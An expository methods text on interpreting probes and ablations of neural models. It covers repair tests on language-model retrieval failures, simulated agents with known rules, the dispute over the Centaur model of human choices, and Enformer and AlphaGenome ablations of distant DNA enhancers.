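A probe may also miss information because it reads the wrong place. In the KEY1 task with 256 tokens of filler, a probe at the last position read the right value in only 8.3% of errors at the middle layer, but in 73.9% at the final layer. The later layers could not have produced the value without information from the prompt. At the middle layer, the value was probably still stored at the earlier position where the prompt had stated it, and later layers copied it to the last position. A researcher who probed only the last position at the middle layer would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the value. Barez and colleagues warn against treating low probe accuracy as proof that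 a property isn't encoded.

### Confirm the diagnosis with a repair

A change that adds no new facts should improve a model's answers if the model has the information but fails to use it, and should do little if the information is missing. Researchers have tried three kinds of such changes.

**Restating the value.** As the first section mentioned, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 when Karim and colleagues repeated KEY1's value every 128 tokens. The repair also worked for other models and tasks. These are percentages correct:

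| Model and task | Filler length (tokens) | Normal prompt | Value restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, KEY1 | 256 | 20.3 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, KEY1 | 1,024 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, first of three values | 1,024 | 0.0 | 76.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, first of three values | 1,024 | 44.0 | 96.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, KEY1 | 2,048 | 0.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, first of three values | 2,048 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

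In the one failure, Llama had mostly stopped answering with any of the candidate words, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong one.

Restating a value adds no fact to the prompt, but it indicates which fact matters, because the repeated line gives only the value that the question asks for. In a more natural task based on notes, the extra line raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 33% to 100% even with no filler, so distance could not have been the obstacle. Karim and colleagues describe two useful controls, repeating an irrelevant line or repeating the competing value, but report results only for repeating the true value. Repeating both keys would be another useful control, since it would bring the evidence closer without pointing to the answer.

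Restating the value near the question would help a model that had lost it as much as one that had kept it. With 256 tokens of filler, restating the value fixed at least 96% of Qwen's errors, even though the probe had failed to find the right value in about a quarter of the wrong-candidate errors. This shows that the model can do the task when the value is close by, but not that the final state contained the value before it was restated.

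Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the model's attention weight on the object's region by about 7.4, relative to everything else, at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where their probe had found the evidence and 12% of those where it had not. It also made 4.7% of previously right answers wrong.

This repair gives the model a hint about where to look, because the experimenters took the region from human annotations. But both groups of errors received the same hint, so the hint alone cannot explain why one group improved twice as much. That makes the comparison better evidence than the overall improvement. A control that raises attention to a different region of the same size would strengthen it further, because when there are only a few possible answers, any disturbance that changes a wrong answer will sometimes produce the right one. The groups may also differ in difficulty,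 since large, clear objects are probably easier to decode with the probe and easier for the model to get right with any kind of help.

Raising attention everywhere at once left about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence uncorrected. The intervention is crude, so this result does not refute the diagnosis, but this repair did not confirm it for most of the 84.4% and 70.0%.

Singh and colleagues used self-distillation, a repair that gives no hint about the question. Their task is to count rectangles and trapeziums from either a picture of the shapes or the code that draws them, with the lines of code in random order. The code completely determines the picture, yet models that did well with the picture did badly with the code. Training on images had not helped with the code, since vision-language versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral scored about the same on it as their text-only counterparts.

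They then made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The "teacher" received the picture and stayed fixed. The "student" received only the code, and they trained it until its internal states at the position just before the answer resembled the teacher's at every layer. Neither copy saw a question or a correct count during training. Afterwards the student usually did better on the code than the original model, including on scenes with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on scenes with at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples.

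The student received no new facts at test time, and nobody had told it to count shapes, so by the reasoning above, the information must have been available in the code. But the repair changed the model's weights, so it could have taught the model to encode something it had not encoded before. The probes suggest that it did. Before the repair, the vision-language models' states held no more visual structure for the code than those of the text-only models, although both held more than a random model's. The original failure was therefore probably one of encoding, although the paper's subtitle describes it as a failure to use visual representations. Repeating the probes on the student would test this. If the shapes become much easier to read from its states, the training improved the encoding. Otherwise, it more likely taught the model to use what was already there.

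## Decide what the result says about the world

An ablation is an experiment on a model, but researchers often want to learn about whatever produced the model's data. They train a network to predict people's choices or the activity of genes, remove an input, and take a small effect as evidence that people or cells hardly depend on it. This mixes up three claims:

1. This model does not use the input.
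2. The input adds nothing to prediction when the other inputs are available.
3. The process that produced the data does not depend on the input.

In an invented example, a loan officer approves an application if the applicant's income is above a threshold, and considers nothing else. The bank's software prints a star on the form next to incomes above the threshold. A model that predicts the officer's decisions receives both the income and the star but uses only the star.

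Suppose the software gets the star wrong on one form in ten. The model's output stays the same without the income, so the first claim is true. The second is false, because a model that used the income would be right every time instead of nine times in ten. Now suppose the star is always correct. The income then adds nothing to prediction, but the officer still decides by income, so the third claim is false.

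The reverse inferences fail too. A model trained without the income would depend entirely on the star, although the officer never looks at it.

A fixed-model ablation tests the first claim and a retrained ablation tests the second. The third claim is about what would happen if someone changed the input to the process itself. To test it, the experimenter must either experiment on that process or use a process whose rules they already know.

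### Agents with known rules

Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, used artificial agents to find out how far a model's response to an ablation matches that of the process behind its data. In the main task, an agent chooses 200 times among four options. Each option pays a reward between 0 and 100, and the average rewards drift over time. The agent keeps an estimate Q of each option's value and updates the chosen option's estimate after each reward r:

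Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new reward. Each agent also has a habit, which is either to repeat its last choice or to avoid it. A weight w sets the balance between the two, from habit alone at w = 0 to learned values alone at w = 1. The agent takes the option with the highest combined score 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise.

Xie trained a GRU (a network that reads a sequence step by step) and a small Transformer, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, to predict the choices of 1,000 agents at each of seven weights. Separate versions received the past choices without the rewards.

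The fixed-model ablation used *donor replacement*. Xie replaced the whole reward sequence in each agent's record with another agent's and left the choices unchanged. Xie then fed the altered record to the agent's own rule, which is the true process, to show how a perfectly faithful model would respond.

These are the results for 250 new agents at w = 1. The loss is the average −log p of the agent's actual choice, in nats. An even guess among four options gives a loss of 1.386.

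| Predictor | Loss, real rewards | Loss, donor rewards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True process | 0.356 | 2.423 | 2.067 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.870 | 0.458 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.547 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.392 | 0.586 | 0.194 |

All three networks predicted the choices well, but the replacement hurt their predictions far less than it hurt those of the true process. Apart from the random picks, the agents' choices were guided only by rewards, yet a researcher who saw only the Transformer's 0.084 might conclude that the agents paid little attention to them.

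### Past choices carry the information

The versions trained without rewards also predicted well. At w = 1, Llama's loss was 0.475 without rewards and 0.392 with them. At every weight, all three networks trained without rewards predicted better than four simple rules, such as assuming a fixed chance that the agent repeats its last choice. So the second claim is nearly true of these agents, and the third is false.

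The likely reason is that the choices already contain much of the information in the rewards, since an agent that keeps choosing the same option has probably found it rewarding. Xie does not claim that the networks work out the missing rewards, because they may have learned other regularities in the choices.

Redundancy can also explain the weak response to donor rewards. The donor's rewards conflict with the agent's real choices, and a network that has learned to use both can keep relying on the choices. The agent's own rule at w = 1 uses only the rewards, so it favors the wrong option.

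About half of the true process's increase in loss comes from this false information. With no information, the rule's loss would have risen by 1.03, to 1.386. Xie tested a similar case on another set of agents by setting every past reward to 50. The agents' estimates all start at 50, so the four options stay tied and the rule gives each a probability of 0.25. This raised the true process's loss by 1.043, while donor replacement raised it by 2.060 in the same agents. Rewards therefore looked about twice as important under donor replacement, even though Xie knew the process exactly.

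Deleting the rewards from the record gave a more misleading result. It raised the Transformer's loss by 0.220 at w = 1 and by 0.257 at w = 0, where rewards did not influence the agents' choices. The unfamiliar input (distribution shift) probably caused the increase at w = 0, so the increase at w = 1 is not evidence that the agents used rewards.

### Better prediction with a less faithful response

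A total loss can hide differences between two responses, because errors on different choices may cancel out. Xie therefore also compared the changes in the individual probabilities:

response error = average of ½ Σ |change in the model's probability − change in the process's probability|

The sum runs over the options. Suppose the replacement moves 0.90 of the process's probability from option 1 to option 2, but only 0.20 of the model's. The error is ½ × (0.70 + 0.70), or 0.70.

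Xie included a standard learning model from psychology, with a single learning rate for all agents and no habit. At w = 1 it predicted worse than every network, with a loss of 0.556. But its response error was lower, at 0.407, compared with 0.501 for the GRU, 0.539 for Llama and 0.592 for the Transformer. Xie suggests that its response may be more faithful partly because it updates its estimates as the agents do. At lower values of w, where habit matters more, it can be a poor approximation of the agents.

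The order changed in a second task. Agents explored maps of 25 squares, where neighbouring squares tend to have similar rewards, and used each reward to estimate the value of nearby squares. At w = 1, donor replacement raised the loss by 1.504 for the true process, 0.715 for Llama, 0.429 for the GRU and only 0.015 for the Transformer. This time Llama beat the simple model on both measures, with a loss of 1.946 against 2.182 and a response error of 0.368 against 0.487. The simple model treats every square separately, so it cannot learn about a square from its neighbours.

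Which model would respond more faithfully therefore could not be inferred from accuracy or model type. Xie also used neural networks to generate the choices, to see whether the simple model had benefited from resembling the agents. In one such test, a newly trained GRU predicted better than the simple model in all 21 conditions but had a lower response error in only 12. The networks that generated the choices responded weakly to rewards, so the test cannot settle whether the resemblance had helped the simple model.

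Even the figure of 2.067 does not measure the effect of giving an agent different rewards, because donor replacement keeps the original choices and a live agent would have gone on to make different ones.

### The dispute over Centaur

Nobody knows the true rule behind human choices, so a model fitted to them can't be checked against it. Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025 on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did. Critics soon argued that it relied on shortcuts. Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu found that most of its accuracy survived when the prompt contained only past choices, and Liu and Ding found that removing the task instructions made its predictions only slightly worse. Each study covered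 only four experiments.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran broader ablations on 27 experiments. They did not use Centaur itself, but eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that they had trained on the same data. They measured *retention*:

R = (ln k − L_ablated) / (ln k − L_original)

Here k is the number of possible responses, ln k is the loss from a uniform guess, and each L is the model's loss with that version of the prompt. Retention is 1 if the ablation leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss to ln k. It is similar to the recovered fraction, but its baseline is a uniform guess instead of the score without evidence.

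| Prompt | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback made vague ("a shape", "some points") | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

The last two prompts kept a minimal statement of the possible responses.

Retention can be below zero even when the model picks the right response most of the time. In an invented case with two responses, the original loss is 0.45. After the ablation, the model always gives one response a probability of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time. Its loss is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765. This is more than ln 2, or 0.693, so retention is −0.29. If the model preferred the same responses but gave them a probability of 0.7, its loss would be 0.611 and retention would be 0.34.

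A model that has no information and spreads its probability evenly scores zero, so missing information alone cannot explain a negative score. The model must also be too confident, which can easily happen when a model trained on complete prompts receives vague ones. If the loss covers the model's whole vocabulary, the score can also fall below zero because the model gives probability to words that are not valid responses.

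Oh and Gobet conclude that choice history alone is not enough to account for the models' performance. Their results support this for the models they trained, which depend on having the stimuli and feedback in the prompt. But they define the strongest version of the shortcut hypothesis as a claim about the data, namely that past choices already carry all the available information about the next one. Ablating the inputs of a fixed model cannot test that claim. Testing it requires models trained on past choices alone, like those in the artificial task. When Llama was trained without rewards in that task, its retention by the same formula was (1.386 − 0.475)/(1.386 − 0.392), or 0.92.

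They also write in their summary that masking the stimuli and feedback destroys 75.7% of the learned information. That figure is this step's share of the total fall in retention, from 1.00 to −0.26. The step itself lowered retention from 0.84 to −0.12, a drop nearly as large as the model's entire original advantage over guessing.

Oh and Gobet partly agree with Xie and Zhu. They report that the finding holds for the two sequential tasks that both pairs examined, but not on average over the 27 experiments.

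These results don't show how much participants relied on each kind of information. Retention was 0.84 without the instructions, but people could hardly have taken part in most of these experiments without being told what the response keys meant. The model can often work out the task from earlier trials, and it has also trained on data from other participants in the same experiment.

Oh and Gobet's other test comes closer to a calibration, because the design of an experiment partly determines the right answer. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and each set of three is independent of the last. The order of earlier trials should therefore matter little, and shuffling them hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, each offer of money depends on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. The second result is weaker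 evidence because shuffling produces sequences of offers that the experiment could never have generated, and the models may have reacted to that instead of tracking how offers depend on answers.

### Distant DNA that a model barely uses

Biologists can change the process itself, at least in cells. Enformer, a model from 2021, takes about 196,000 bases (letters) of DNA centred on the start of a gene and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, including the gene's activity. The input is this long partly because *enhancers*, stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity, can lie tens of thousands of bases away from the gene.

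Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, kept windows of different sizes around the gene's start and replaced the rest of Enformer's input with N, the letter for an unknown base. They refitted a regression that converts Enformer's output into activity in human tissues. A window of 1,001 bases explained about two thirds as much variation as the full input. The outer two thirds of the input added about 1%.

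Yet the same outer region contains about a quarter of the experimentally confirmed enhancers within Enformer's range. Researchers had confirmed these by silencing each enhancer in living cells and measuring the gene's activity. Karollus and colleagues imitated this in the model by shuffling 2,000 bases around each of 522 confirmed enhancers. The median effect was about 20% in the cells and about 4% in Enformer, and the gap was widest for distant enhancers.

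Some of the gap may come from selection, because an enhancer is more likely to count as confirmed if its measured effect happens to be large. But in another comparison, which used short stretches of DNA placed close together, the promoter (the region at the gene's start) explained 54% of the measured variation and 90% of the variation in Enformer's predictions. Enformer therefore seems to give enhancers too little weight even when they are nearby.

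Such a model can still predict well overall. Its predictions correlated at 0.79 with measured activity in the median tissue, but that figure compares different genes, which differ greatly in their promoters. An enhancer can be vital to one gene and add almost nothing to a score calculated over thousands. Karollus and colleagues also point out that sequences resembling enhancers are equally common at every distance from the gene, while confirmed enhancers cluster near it. A model that cannot tell which distant candidates are real may do best by discounting them all. *In silico prediction of variant effects* (Sendrowski, Bataillon and Ramstein, 2025) describes a similar mismatch in Enformer, which predicts differences between genes well but differences between people poorly.

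*Iterative improvement of deep learning models using synthetic regulatory genomics* (2025) reports a starker example from a test on engineered DNA. *Sox2*, a gene active in mouse stem cells, needs a distant control region, and deleting that region should abolish the gene's activity. Enformer's predictions of *Sox2* activity missed this effect entirely. But for 70 engineered versions of the region, its predictions of how accessible the region's DNA is correlated well with the gene's measured activity. So the model captured much of what mattered in the control region but did not use it to predict the gene's activity.

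The same paper shows that the choice of background can determine the result. When the researchers moved the control region nearer to *Sox2* or farther away, Enformer predicted no clear effect of distance, although distance has an effect in experiments. Earlier work had reported that Enformer predicts a steep effect of distance for other enhancers. The researchers reproduced that result with shuffled natural DNA as the background, but the predicted effect disappeared for many of the same enhancers in a different artificial background.

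Newer models do gain from long inputs. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) introduced AlphaGenome, which takes a million bases as input, in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. When they shortened the input to the trained model, its performance fell steadily. Models trained and tested on shorter inputs often did about as well as the full model given inputs of the same length, so the fixed-model and retrained ablations broadly agree. In an outside test, *DeepVRegulome* (2025) found that AlphaGenome predicted the effects of DNA variants better with a million bases than with 16,000.

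AlphaGenome also identified confirmed enhancers more than 10,000 bases from their target genes better than Borzoi, an earlier model, but Avsec and colleagues report that both models still underestimate the effects of very distant enhancers. In *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome*, Murphy, Nagai and Koo (2026) list rigorous evaluation against experiments on distant DNA as a remaining issue. If a model is more accurate with longer inputs, that does not by itself show that it gives each distant enhancer the right weight.

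### A large effect can mislead too

A model may also respond strongly to an input that has little to do with the process. Baranwal, Baranwal and Tandon (2026), in *The Dark Regulome*, masked 30,448 stretches of DNA near 92 human genes, one at a time. One of their models, Caduceus, learned only to predict missing bases. They scored each stretch by how much masking it changed the average log-probability of the bases within 10,000 positions of the gene's start.

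Some of the largest effects came from transposable elements, repetitive sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. Baranwal and colleagues conclude that ranking elements by effect reflects their length and how predictable their sequence is, and does not show which ones regulate genes. Every type of element changed the score by nearly the same amount per thousand masked bases, between 0.94 and 0.96. Six simple features, including length and distance from the gene, were enough to identify the top tenth of elements almost perfectly.

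Baranwal and colleagues do accept another pattern as real. Masking elements within 10,000 bases of the gene's start changed the score by about 0.21 on average, while masking those farther away changed it by less than 0.001. The scoring may have produced much of this contrast, because it covers exactly those 10,000 bases on either side, so masking an element there alters the bases being scored. They report that the pattern persists with other ranges and other replacements, so this may not be the whole explanation.

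### Calibrate the ablation first

Before interpreting an ablation as evidence about an unknown process, an experimenter should try it on data from a known one. Based on Xie's procedure, this takes four steps:

1. Write a simulator that resembles the real task, including the ways in which several inputs carry the same information. Vary how much the simulated process depends on the input, starting from zero.
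2. Train the same kind of model on the simulated data, in the same way as the real one.
3. Make the same replacement in the model's input and in the input to the simulated process, and compare how their outputs change. Include a simple model and one that has the correct form but has to estimate its parameters.
4. Check that the model's response is close to zero when the process does not depend on the input, and that it grows as the dependence grows.

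Deleting rewards from the Transformer's input fails the last check because the effect was larger at w = 0 than at w = 1. Donor replacement does better because its effects generally grew with w, but they were much too small. If a model like this showed a clear effect in real data, that might suggest that people use rewards, but a small effect would not show that people make little use of them.

Passing these checks cannot prove that the conclusion holds for real data, because the real process may differ from the simulator. Failing them is more informative, because there is little reason to trust an ablation on real data if it gives the wrong answer when the rules are known.

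Where researchers can change the real process, they can calibrate against the measured effect instead. The enhancer experiments do this for Enformer, and also show why a single correction factor would not work. Multiplying its predictions by five would match the effect of the median enhancer, but would still understate the effects of distant enhancers and could overstate those of enhancers close to the gene. For a model of human choices, researchers could change the rewards for a randomly chosen group of participants and compare the resulting change in behaviour with the model's prediction.
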